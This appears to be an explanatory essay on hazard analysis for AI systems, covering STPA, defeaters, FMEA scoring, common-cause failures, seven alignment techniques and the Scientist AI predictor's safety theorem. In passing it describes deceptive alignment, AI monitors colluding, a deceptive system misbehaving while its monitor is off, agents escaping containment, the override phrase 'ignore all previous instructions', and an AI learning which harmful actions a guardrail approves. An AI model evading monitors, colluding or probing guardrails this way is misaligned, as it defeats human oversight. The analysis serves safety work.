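Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for harm that comes from how the parts of a system control one another. It starts from losses that people want to avoid, and from *hazards*, which *E-LENS* (2025) defines as states where no loss has happened yet but one could follow. Suppose a risk officer supervises the trading system and can halt it at any time. The analysis would go as follows:

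1. **Name the losses.** Investors lose their savings in a market crash.
2. **Name the hazards.** The market is falling fast and the system keeps selling.
3. **Draw the control structure.** The officer can halt the system, and a screen shows the officer how much profit it has made. The system sends orders to the exchange and receives prices.
4. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. In this case, the danger is that the officer doesn't halt the system during a crash.
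5. **Explain how each one could happen.** The officer's instructions are to halt the system if it loses money. It makes money by selling as the market falls, so the screen shows a rising profit and the officer leaves it running.

The accident happens even though the quantilizer picks its trades correctly, the screen shows the true profit, and the officer follows the instructions. An FMEA worksheet could have a row for each of them and still leave out the accident. The fix is to show the officer the market index as well, and to change the instructions. Training by debate has a failure of the same kind, called an obfuscated argument, in which a false argument is so long and complicated that an honest opponent can't find the mistake.

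STPA is the better choice when safety depends on people or other software supervising the AI system. It requires a description of who controls what, so it is of little use when a proposal describes only a training method. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an existing sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI system and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. This single case is a reason to try STPA, but it doesn't prove that STPA finds more than other methods do. Mylius suggests using it alongside AI companies' existing safety measures to check what those measures cover.

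### Denying each condition in turn

The third search starts from the scope statement. It is the most direct way to attack a proof, because a correct proof can only stop applying to the world if one of its conditions is false:

1. Take one condition and write down its opposite as a claim about the world.
2. Ask what could make the opposite true, including things that happen only after the system has been running for a while.
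3. Find the step of the argument that uses the condition, and work out what is left of the guarantee without it.
4. Write the result as a defeater that names that step.
5. Answer the defeater with evidence, change the design, or record it as a risk that remains.

The quantilizer's first condition is that the source is as safe as the analyst assumes. The condition fails if the source is more dangerous than that, which can happen if the source changes. A trading firm, for example, would probably retrain the source from time to time on recent trades. If the system itself made those trades, the source would no longer be a record of what humans do.

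The guarantee can weaken quickly from one system to the next. If the source causes a catastrophe with probability 10^-8 and *q* = 0.01, the first system's limit is 10^-6. If the firm trains the next source only on that system's trades, the new source could have a risk of 10^-6, which makes the second system's limit 10^-4. The third system's limit is 10^-2 and the fourth's is 1, which guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, since it requires the dangerous trades to be among the most profitable every time. But it can happen without anyone making a mistake, and the proof is correct for each system on its own.

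Denying conditions can only test the conditions on the list. The Wi-Fi proof, for example, had no stated condition about when devices install keys. The other two searches can fill such gaps. If a story or a worksheet row leads to harm even though every listed condition holds, either the list is missing a condition or the guarantee covers too little.

It is easy to lose track of what a search has found, especially when the people who ran it leave. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 things that a record of a defeater should include. A card based on their scheme might look like this for the retraining problem:

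| Entry | Retraining on the system's own trades |
|---|---|
| Challenge | The source becomes more dangerous each time the firm retrains it |
| How it came up | An analyst denied condition 1 before anyone had built the system |
| Step it affects | The claim that the source's risk is at most 10^-8 |
| What it assumes | The firm's records don't show which trades the system made |
| Consequence | The limit can grow a hundredfold with each retraining |
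| Response | Label the system's trades and leave them out of the training data |
| Risk that remains | Human traders may start to copy the system |
| Look again when | The firm retrains the source or gives traders access to the system |

The entry on the challenge's assumptions lets other people dispute the challenge. For example, if the firm already labels its trades, that mostly answers this defeater. Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping the challenges that reviewers rejected, and the reasons, because a later reader can learn as much from them as from the accepted ones. They have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't yet studied whether using them improves safety analyses.

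### Using language models to search

Language models can produce defeaters much faster than people, and the harder problem so far has been deciding which ones are any good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, 2026) studied 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two real safety arguments, one about a car's adaptive cruise control and the other about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered.

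One of the better defeaters was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss, and it identified the claim this affected. A weaker one was that the cruise control used a "black box" radar and machine-learning system. This was a sensible reason to worry, but the defeater didn't identify any claim in the argument that would fail.

The experts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for the reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, where the experts gave the same score to 42 out of 75. The disagreement was milder than this sounds, because both experts thought most of the reasons were good. One gave the top score to 55 of them and the other to 50, but they didn't agree on which. The experts agreed most on where the flaw lay, perhaps because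 a reader can check whether a defeater names a specific claim.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.84. Such a program could help sort a long list of defeaters. But it learned what two people consider a good defeater, not whether the flaw is real, and the scores don't show how many real flaws the language model missed.

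Other reviews of this work were also cautious. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls the use of language models promising, but notes that the methods cover a limited range of flaws and depend on human judgement. Graydon (2025), whom Rohlinger and colleagues cite, warns that a generic hunt for defeaters may not replace a safety analysis, because people now use "defeater" for hazards and failures as well as for flaws in an argument. Much of the evidence is also old by AI standards. The collider and cruise-control defeaters date from 2024, and one method in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses GPT-4 Turbo. Current models are far more capable, so these studies are a poor guide to what a model could find today.

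AI systems already do well at finding failures that a computer can confirm, such as the memory error that an AI agent found in the Lean runtime, which anyone could reproduce. A design on paper usually can't be run, so a person has to judge whether each proposed failure makes sense. The model can do some of the sorting in advance if an analyst asks it to name the exact condition or step that each defeater attacks. The analyst can then discard any defeater that doesn't name one and have two people score the rest separately before they compare notes. Where they disagree, the argument for safety may itself be unclear.

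### When to stop searching

No search can show that there is nothing left to find. Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety even if his project succeeded. At best he expected convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break them. Most analysts have less time than that, and these rules can help them decide when they have done enough:

1. **Stop adding detail to a story when more detail wouldn't change how it ends.** Nobody can specify every parameter of an imaginary network. If the doubtful steps have survived closer inspection, treat the story as plausible.
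2. **If a failure defeats the guarantee, go back to the design.** A longer list of objections to a design that has to change anyway is of little use. Before repairing it, though, check whether the same failure would defeat similar designs, since that could save several rounds of repairs.
3. **Don't stop while there are blanks.** Every part, every command and every condition should have an entry, even if it only says that the analyst looked and found nothing.
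4. **After that, stop when new people mostly find what is already on the list.** ARC saw this kind of repetition in its contest, where most of the 197 proposals explored approaches that it had already considered. But everyone who entered had read the same report. Repetition means more when the newcomers use a different method or come from a different field.
5. **Search longer when the harm would be worse or harder to undo.** For a system that recommends films, one pass through the worksheet may be plenty. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, a week without a new failure is a weak reason to stop.
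6. **Close every defeater or say why it is still open.** Each one needs an answer, a change to the design or an acknowledged risk, together with an event that would reopen the question. For the trading system, one such event is the next time the firm retrains the source.

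## Judging how much each failure takes away

A thorough search can turn up dozens of failures, some of which hardly matter. To decide which ones deserve work, an analyst can start by asking what remains of the guarantee after each failure.

Some failures weaken the guarantee by a calculable amount. For example, if the quantilizer's source is ten times as dangerous as assumed, the limit on expected harm is ten times as high. The proof still holds with the new number, so the only remaining question is whether the new limit is low enough.

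Other failures make the guarantee void. If a trained approximation picks a trade that the source would never pick, the proof puts no limit on the expected cost. The trade may well be harmless, but any confidence in it has to come from other evidence, such as test results. The guarantee is also effectively void when nobody knows how wrong a condition is. If the source's risk could be as high as 1%, the limit for *q* = 0.01 is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

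Other harms fall outside the guarantee, such as a crash caused by three trades that would each be safe alone. These harms can happen even when every condition holds and the proof is flawless, so improving the proof won't help. The designers need a wider guarantee or a separate protection, and until they have one, these harms belong in the scope statement under "not covered".

### Noticing the failure in time

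The failure of a guarantee matters much less if the system detects the problem and switches to a safe fallback. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which collects risk-management strategies for systems built on language models, includes designs that fail safely or lose their functions gradually. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success if an AI system detects a gap in its reasoning and declines to answer or asks a person. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. An assistant that said it couldn't confirm the date would have been more reliable, though less helpful.

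How much a failure takes away also depends on when it is detected. Suppose a software fault makes the quantilizer pick the top trade every time. If the best 1% contains 50 equally likely trades, a working system would pick the same trade all five times in only about one in six million runs of five picks, so five identical picks are a strong sign of the fault. But if the top trade can crash the market, an alarm after the fifth pick is too late to prevent that.

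The fallback also needs analysis, because halting the system can be unsafe. If the system has made a risky trade but not yet the one meant to offset it, halting leaves the firm with the whole risk.

### Checking a condition without assuming it

Some conditions are easy to check. For example, a program can compare orders with confirmations to see whether the link to the exchange sent anything twice. Other conditions, such as a source risk of 10^-8, can be checked in principle but not in practice.

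The worst conditions to rely on are those that nobody can check without already having the safety they are meant to supply. Suppose a design is safe if its reporter, the part that answers questions about what the AI system knows, is honest even when a camera shows a false picture. To test that, the developers would need to know what really happened in those cases, which is the information they wanted from the reporter. Critics say that a Bayesian bound on harm linked to the Scientist AI is circular in a similar way.

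A guarantee with a circular condition mostly restates the problem. Sometimes the designers can replace the condition with a weaker one they can check. For example, they can filter out trades unlike any on record without knowing which trades are safe.

### Scoring failures from 1 to 1,000

In FMEA, the team ranks failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection, where 10 means people would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the highest numbers first.

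Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied this to an AI tool that plans radiotherapy. Language models suggested possible failures, and experts scored the 79 that were new and made sense. Four of them were:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip the quality check because they assume it has been done | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
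| The AI's outlines of the body are biased for some ethnic groups | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| Staff don't fully understand the procedures or training | 9 | 8 | 1 | 72 |
| Someone imports an older draft of the treatment plan | 6 | 2 | 6 | 72 |

The skipped check got the highest score of the 79. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that people might think the tool had already checked everything, but they said their own clinics had safeguards against this. The right occurrence score therefore depends on the clinic.

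Scores can also rank the most important failures too low. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deceptive alignment, where an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. The paper rates this failure as catastrophic, unlikely but possible, and extremely hard to detect, and expects an extreme score. But if "unlikely but possible" means a 2 for occurrence, the product is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, well below the score for the skipped radiotherapy check. The two analyses use different severity scales, but on a single scale that stops at 10, the death of one patient and the deaths of millions could get similar scores.

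*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" because it treats ranks as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that the occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear, but still multiplies the scores for consistency and convenience.

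Multiplying the scores can put two failures in the wrong order. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 give 125, while 10, 1 and 10 give only 100. But if each step on every scale stands for a tenfold increase, the correct way to combine the scores is to add them, which gives 15 and 21. The second failure is then a million times as large a risk as the first, because its total is six steps higher.

Failures with equal products can also differ greatly. Two of the radiotherapy failures score 72, but one is severe, common and obvious, while the other is moderate, rare and fairly hard to spot. If each became one rank harder to detect, the first would score 144 and the second 84.

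The numbers also depend heavily on who assigns them. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) describes two similar teams at the same organisation that analysed the same process. They drew similar maps of it but found different failures and gave very different scores. It recommends keeping the mapping and the discussion but not relying on the numbers. In the radiotherapy study, the language models' average product was 110 and the experts' was 36, mostly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Those models are now old, and current ones may score differently.

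Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, ranks failures without multiplying their ratings, sorting by severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Written in that order, the ratings of the two failures that tied at 72 become 981 and 626, so the more severe one comes first. One reader asked whether an 811 is really a bigger risk than a 799. The objection is fair, since the 811 is very rare and easy to spot. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry's current handbook uses a table to combine the three ratings, so that a high severity can't be hidden by multiplication.

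Sorting failures by severity is safer while the design is still on paper, because occurrence is mostly guesswork at that stage. Wheeler dislikes FMEA in general for that reason, but thinks it can still help at this stage by showing whether anyone has overlooked something.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Unlike ranks, probabilities can be multiplied, and a short calculation with them is often more useful than a score out of 1,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is:

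P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. For a guarantee, A also requires all the conditions to be true. The earlier limit of ε + δ assumes the worst case, in which P(X|not A) is 1.

Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to 10^-6, there is a 3% chance that a condition is false, and harm has a 10% chance of happening in that case. The total is at most:

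(0.000001 × 0.97) + (0.10 × 0.03) ≈ 0.003

This is about 3,000 times the proved bound. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a tighter proof would barely help. Halving the chance that the condition is false would roughly halve the total, as would a fallback that halved the chance of harm when it is false. Once a proof is this strong, the designers should focus on checking conditions and building fallbacks.

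The 3% and the 10% are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the chance of harm when a condition is false is 1% instead of 10%, the total is still about 300 times the bound. To get the total down to twice the bound, the designers would need the chance of a false condition and the chance of harm if it is false to each be something like one in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence about how often careful arguments are wrong. By one statistical model's estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions catch only some serious errors, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. Longer arguments have more chances for error. An analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps.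 If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

That analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the mistake. It did no harm, because their corrected estimate was even lower than the original. But nobody should have been as confident in the argument as its bound of two in a billion implied. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme case, in which a physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10^-40. The chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger than that.

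A flawed argument does not always leave a large risk. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post on the same problem, uses a lottery as an example. Misunderstanding the rules gives no reason to think that Bob in particular will win, so his chances stay tiny. The same applies to a harm that nobody can see how to cause. It applies much less to an AI system when people wanted a guarantee because they could already describe how the system might cause the harm.

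Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. The bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A computer-checked proof protects against mistakes in the calculations, but it would not have caught the missing reaction.

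A second, independent argument helps more. Suppose two arguments each have a 3% chance of being flawed, and harm still has a 10% chance of happening if both are. The second term falls from 0.003 to 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.00009. The later collider's safety report used several arguments in this way. One was that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. Another was that if physicists are wrong about decay, cosmic rays would already have created black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

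### Protections that fail together

Designers use the same reasoning when they give a system several layers of protection. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. But a single cause can disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of having a backup. The nuclear industry has led work on these failures since a reactor safety study in 1975.

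The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta factor method, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. The analyst estimates what share of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables all the layers. If that share is half, the common cause strikes 0.5% of the time, and each layer also fails on its own 0.5% of the time. The chance that both fail is then about:

0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.5%

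That is 50 times the figure for independent layers. Even if only a tenth of the failures share a cause, the result is about 0.11%, or 11 times the independent figure. Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps, because the common cause disables them too. If half the failures share a cause, the chance that ten such layers all fail is still about 0.5%.

Adding a less reliable layer that fails for different reasons is therefore often better than adding a more reliable one that shares many failures with the existing layer. Suppose the existing layer fails 1% of the time. If designers add a second layer that also fails 1% of the time and shares half its failures with the first, both fail together 0.5% of the time. If the second layer instead fails 10% of the time but independently of the first, both fail together only 0.1% of the time.

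Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, identify common-cause failures by looking for a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. In AI systems, an obvious coupling mechanism is the underlying model. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates makes the system look safer than it is. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same kind of attack.

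Human decisions can also be a common cause. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity evaluations in which AI agents escaped containment and affected real systems while the ordinary safeguards were reduced or switched off. Setting up the test had removed several protections when containment mattered most. An analyst can look for such cases by listing each layer's conditions and marking any that appear on more than one list.

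### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far well-known alignment techniques share failure modes. They chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes, then used the published literature to argue whether each failure mode applied to each technique. They ran no experiments and call the analysis highly exploratory.

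Four of the techniques are familiar by now: training with human feedback, debate, the Scientist AI and iterated amplification. AI feedback replaces people's ratings with ratings from another AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of activity inside a network that are associated with concepts such as honesty.

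The failure modes are:

- **Cost:** developers won't or can't pay for the technique, often because it makes the system less capable.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** systems start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate against people.
- **Spread:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave in unrelated areas.
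- **Judging:** evaluating work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- **Generalization:** what a system learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table below, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable. "Unclear" covers the pairs that Dung and Mai leave open and those where their own table and text conflict.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalization |
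|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

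Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong, the three techniques that are cheap and easy to add to current training, share five failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong have exactly the same failure modes, so using both may add little protection. Dangerous generalization is the most widely shared problem and affects every technique except the Scientist AI.

The Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from the techniques that are easy to adopt, but both are hard to adopt. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs people to break down every task. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might accept these drawbacks more readily than companies in a race.

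Dung and Mai also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive system, and representation engineering doesn't depend on AI systems refusing to collude or on judging being easy. They write that the combination prevents almost all the failure modes, but when they compare the two techniques, they overlook that both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalization. Nobody yet knows whether the techniques work well together.

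The table is a good way to find possible common causes, but it can't supply a beta factor. A "yes" doesn't indicate how likely the failure is, and two techniques with the same "yes" might still fail at different times. Cost differs from the other problems because it makes developers less likely to use a protection at all, and adding a cheap technique to an expensive one doesn't make the expensive one cheaper.

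### When someone is trying to make the layers fail

All these calculations treat failures as accidents. Critics object that an intelligent adversary can make otherwise unrelated failures coincide. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing (fake messages sent to steal information). Attackers whose first 100 attempts fail can use what they learned to design the next one, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the risk.

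Suppose two independent filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries requests at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get one past both. But if the attacker can see which filter blocked each request, they may be able to find a trick that beats one filter, find another that beats the other, and use both in the same request. That would take about 200 attempts. The attacker could also be the AI system itself. A deceptive system that knows when its monitor is off can wait until then to misbehave.

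Failure rates from ordinary use are, as the objection holds, a poor guide to how a system will withstand a determined attack. Different layers still help, because the attacker has to find a weakness in each one, and designers can make that search harder. If the system locks the attacker out after the first blocked request, the attacker gets only one attempt. For an attacker who can't practise elsewhere, the chance of success is then back to about 0.01% with independent filters and 0.5% if half their failures share a cause. Without a limit like that, an analyst should assume that an attacker can defeat all the layers together, unless there is a specific reason why beating one would make another harder to beat.

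## Worked case: the Scientist AI predictor

The Scientist AI suits this kind of analysis because its designers have published a safety theorem and a list of what the theorem doesn't cover. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the project at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montréal in 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction in November 2026, so for now analysts can mainly examine the design and the argument.

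Bengio and colleagues believe that AI systems acquire unintended goals in two ways. The systems learn to imitate human writing, which is full of human goals. Training then rewards them for answers that people like, which also rewards influencing people. The Scientist AI design is meant to remove both causes.

### How the design works

The first stage sorts the training data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, with the source and the date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false, so the predictor can learn from it without accepting the claim.

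Whenever somebody claims X, training makes the predictor consider "X is true" as one explanation of why they said it. If a chemical really has some property, that fact explains why many papers in several languages report it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than a separate account of each claim would, so the predictor should learn to estimate what is true as well as what people would say. They present this as an assumption that still needs testing.

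The second stage is the predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. It is trained to match a *Bayesian posterior*. To calculate one, you start with a *prior*, which gives every possible theory of the world an initial weight (more for simpler theories), then adjust the weights according to how well each theory explains the data. There are too many theories to do this exactly, so a neural network approximates the result. Another component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might bear on a question, and the predictor can average over them.

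The third part of the design is a rule that no training signal may depend on how the predictor's answers affect the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with the example of a World Cup footballer who wants to make accurate predictions. He can predict that his own team will lose and then play badly on purpose. A predictor that is rewarded in training when its forecasts come true has a similar incentive. The Scientist AI therefore learns from a fixed dataset, and developers must not choose between two versions based on their accuracy after release. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its answers, because training never rewards it for causing them.

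Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. Suppose savers will withdraw their money if the predictor gives their bank a high probability of failing. A 90% forecast of failure and a 5% forecast could then both turn out to be accurate, and choosing between them decides whether the bank survives. The design gives this choice to the *scaffold*, ordinary software around the predictor that follows explicit rules people can inspect.

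The last part of the design is the guardrail, which the scaffold also runs. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

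The guardrail compares the two risks by their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, so a threshold of 0.1 would block it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08 and would get through, though it adds twice as many percentage points. The rule also relies on silence being safe, which may be false if a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

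### The theorem

Even with an honest target, training could stop at a network that is wrong in a dangerous way. The theorem limits the probability of this. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

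Suppose we generated an enormous number of random, untrained networks and sorted them into narrow bands by their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band.

In every band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in each band, and so also on average across all of them. The proof doesn't show that either factor is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute them directly in practice.

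They argue that R_shell is small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. For that to happen, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000 = 10^-20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only for a sense of scale.

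But the figure is so small because it assumes the errors are independent. Suppose one in a million predictors in the band consistently underestimates psychological harm that builds up slowly. Such a predictor could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and R_shell would then be at least 10^-6. This kind of common-cause failure inside a single network is a realistic worry because a neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, and its errors on similar questions tend to be correlated. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors can vary a lot without changing the loss much.

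Bengio and colleagues reply that large errors about harm would raise the loss, because training has to give real weight to questions about harm. How much the loss rises depends on how many such questions there are. If half the weight is spread evenly over ten billion of them, the 10,000 questions that matter for the chatbot carry 0.5 × 10,000/10^10 of the weight, or one part in two million. A predictor could get all 10,000 badly wrong and still have a low loss.

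### Whether training favours dangerous predictors

The case for a small C_bad is that nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. *Consequence-invariance* makes this precise by requiring that training treat two predictors alike if they differ only by swapping future outcomes that the prior can't tell apart.

Consequence invariance prevents only some kinds of steering. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and each forecast of its next move nudges it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the marker to a particular point on the right, because it would have to push equally hard towards the matching point on the left. It can still steer the marker to the middle, because swapping left and right leaves the middle where it is.

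A more basic objection is that good prediction might favour systems with goals. One commenter on the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* thought this unlikely because developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations. The reply was that the best-fitting model may well pursue goals, since such systems are more general than collections of narrow rules. If that is right, training could make goal-directed predictors more common without rewarding any predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

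Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor with a hidden goal would still have to give wrong answers about harm, and that training penalizes those answers. The penalty helps if wrong answers are common, but much less if the predictor goes wrong on only a few thousand questions out of billions, so C_bad is probably the less secure of the two factors.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake:

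| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 1,000 | One in a billion |
| 10^-12 | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10^-6 | 1 million | 100% |

A factor of a trillion is plausible, because training routinely finds networks that nobody would ever generate at random. Suppose dangerous predictors make up one in a trillion of every band before training, and training produces a dangerous predictor half the time. C_bad is then at least 500 billion, and the limit is at least 50%. The theorem is still true, and no bad result could contradict it, because it requires only that C_bad be finite. Even if R_shell were 10^-20,000, a large enough C_bad would cancel it.

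The paper's appendix proves a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if a guardrail that used the exact posterior would be safe, the real one becomes safe in the limit. This only proves convergence, so it doesn't show whether the predictor is safe yet.

### What the designers leave out

Bengio and colleagues list these gaps themselves but don't sort them by how each affects the guarantee. In the last column below, "silent" means the guarantee doesn't cover the harm.

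| Gap | Example | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone removes the guardrail and uses honest answers to do harm | Silent |
| Honest mistakes | One wrong answer about a drug dose kills a patient | Weakened, perhaps until it is useless |
| A posterior that misses the hazard | Nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic | Silent |
| Manipulated data or prior | Someone selects the data so that the forecasts push people towards a harmful decision | Void |
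| Adversarial queries | An attacker looks for questions on which the predictor underestimates harm | Silent |
| Agents built on top | Other software uses the forecasts to pursue a goal | Silent |
| Several predictors interacting | Two trading firms' predictors react to each other and the market crashes | Silent |
| Knowledge that can't be put into words | The network picks up signs of danger that none of its statements express | Weakened by an unknown amount |

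The missed hazard is the most serious gap, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimate. If the predictor matches the posterior perfectly and recommends the new chemical, and people die, the predictor was still safe by the theorem's definition. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

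Honest mistakes are a problem because the argument for a small R_shell applies only to harms that need many errors. If 5% of the predictors in some band would get the drug dose wrong, and that one error alone counts as dangerous, R_shell is at least 5%. C_bad is at least 1, so the limit is also at least 5%.

The argument's stated conditions include a neutral prior and neutral data, so it no longer applies if the data are manipulated. Sorting the data gives some protection because it records a planted falsehood only as a claim somebody made. An attacker therefore has to fool the sorting stage or plant enough claims that the falsehood becomes the best explanation for them.

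The sorting also helps against some adversarial queries. The predictor receives the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record of what somebody wrote, and it has no training in following instructions. But even if the accuracy argument holds, the predictor can be overconfident on some questions that rarely come up in normal use, and an attacker can search for those questions.

This gap affects one of the system's main intended uses. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the research director Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". In that role, another AI system proposes the actions and might learn which harmful ones the guardrail approves. The same announcement summarizes the exclusions fairly and calls the result "not an absolute guarantee", although it doesn't mention adversarial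 queries. Bengio's claim in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that it is possible to build "completely trustworthy" machines is much stronger, and the theorem doesn't support it.

The theorem doesn't cover agents. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and explicit rules determine what happens next. They treat the predictor as one layer of protection alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on the agent's access.

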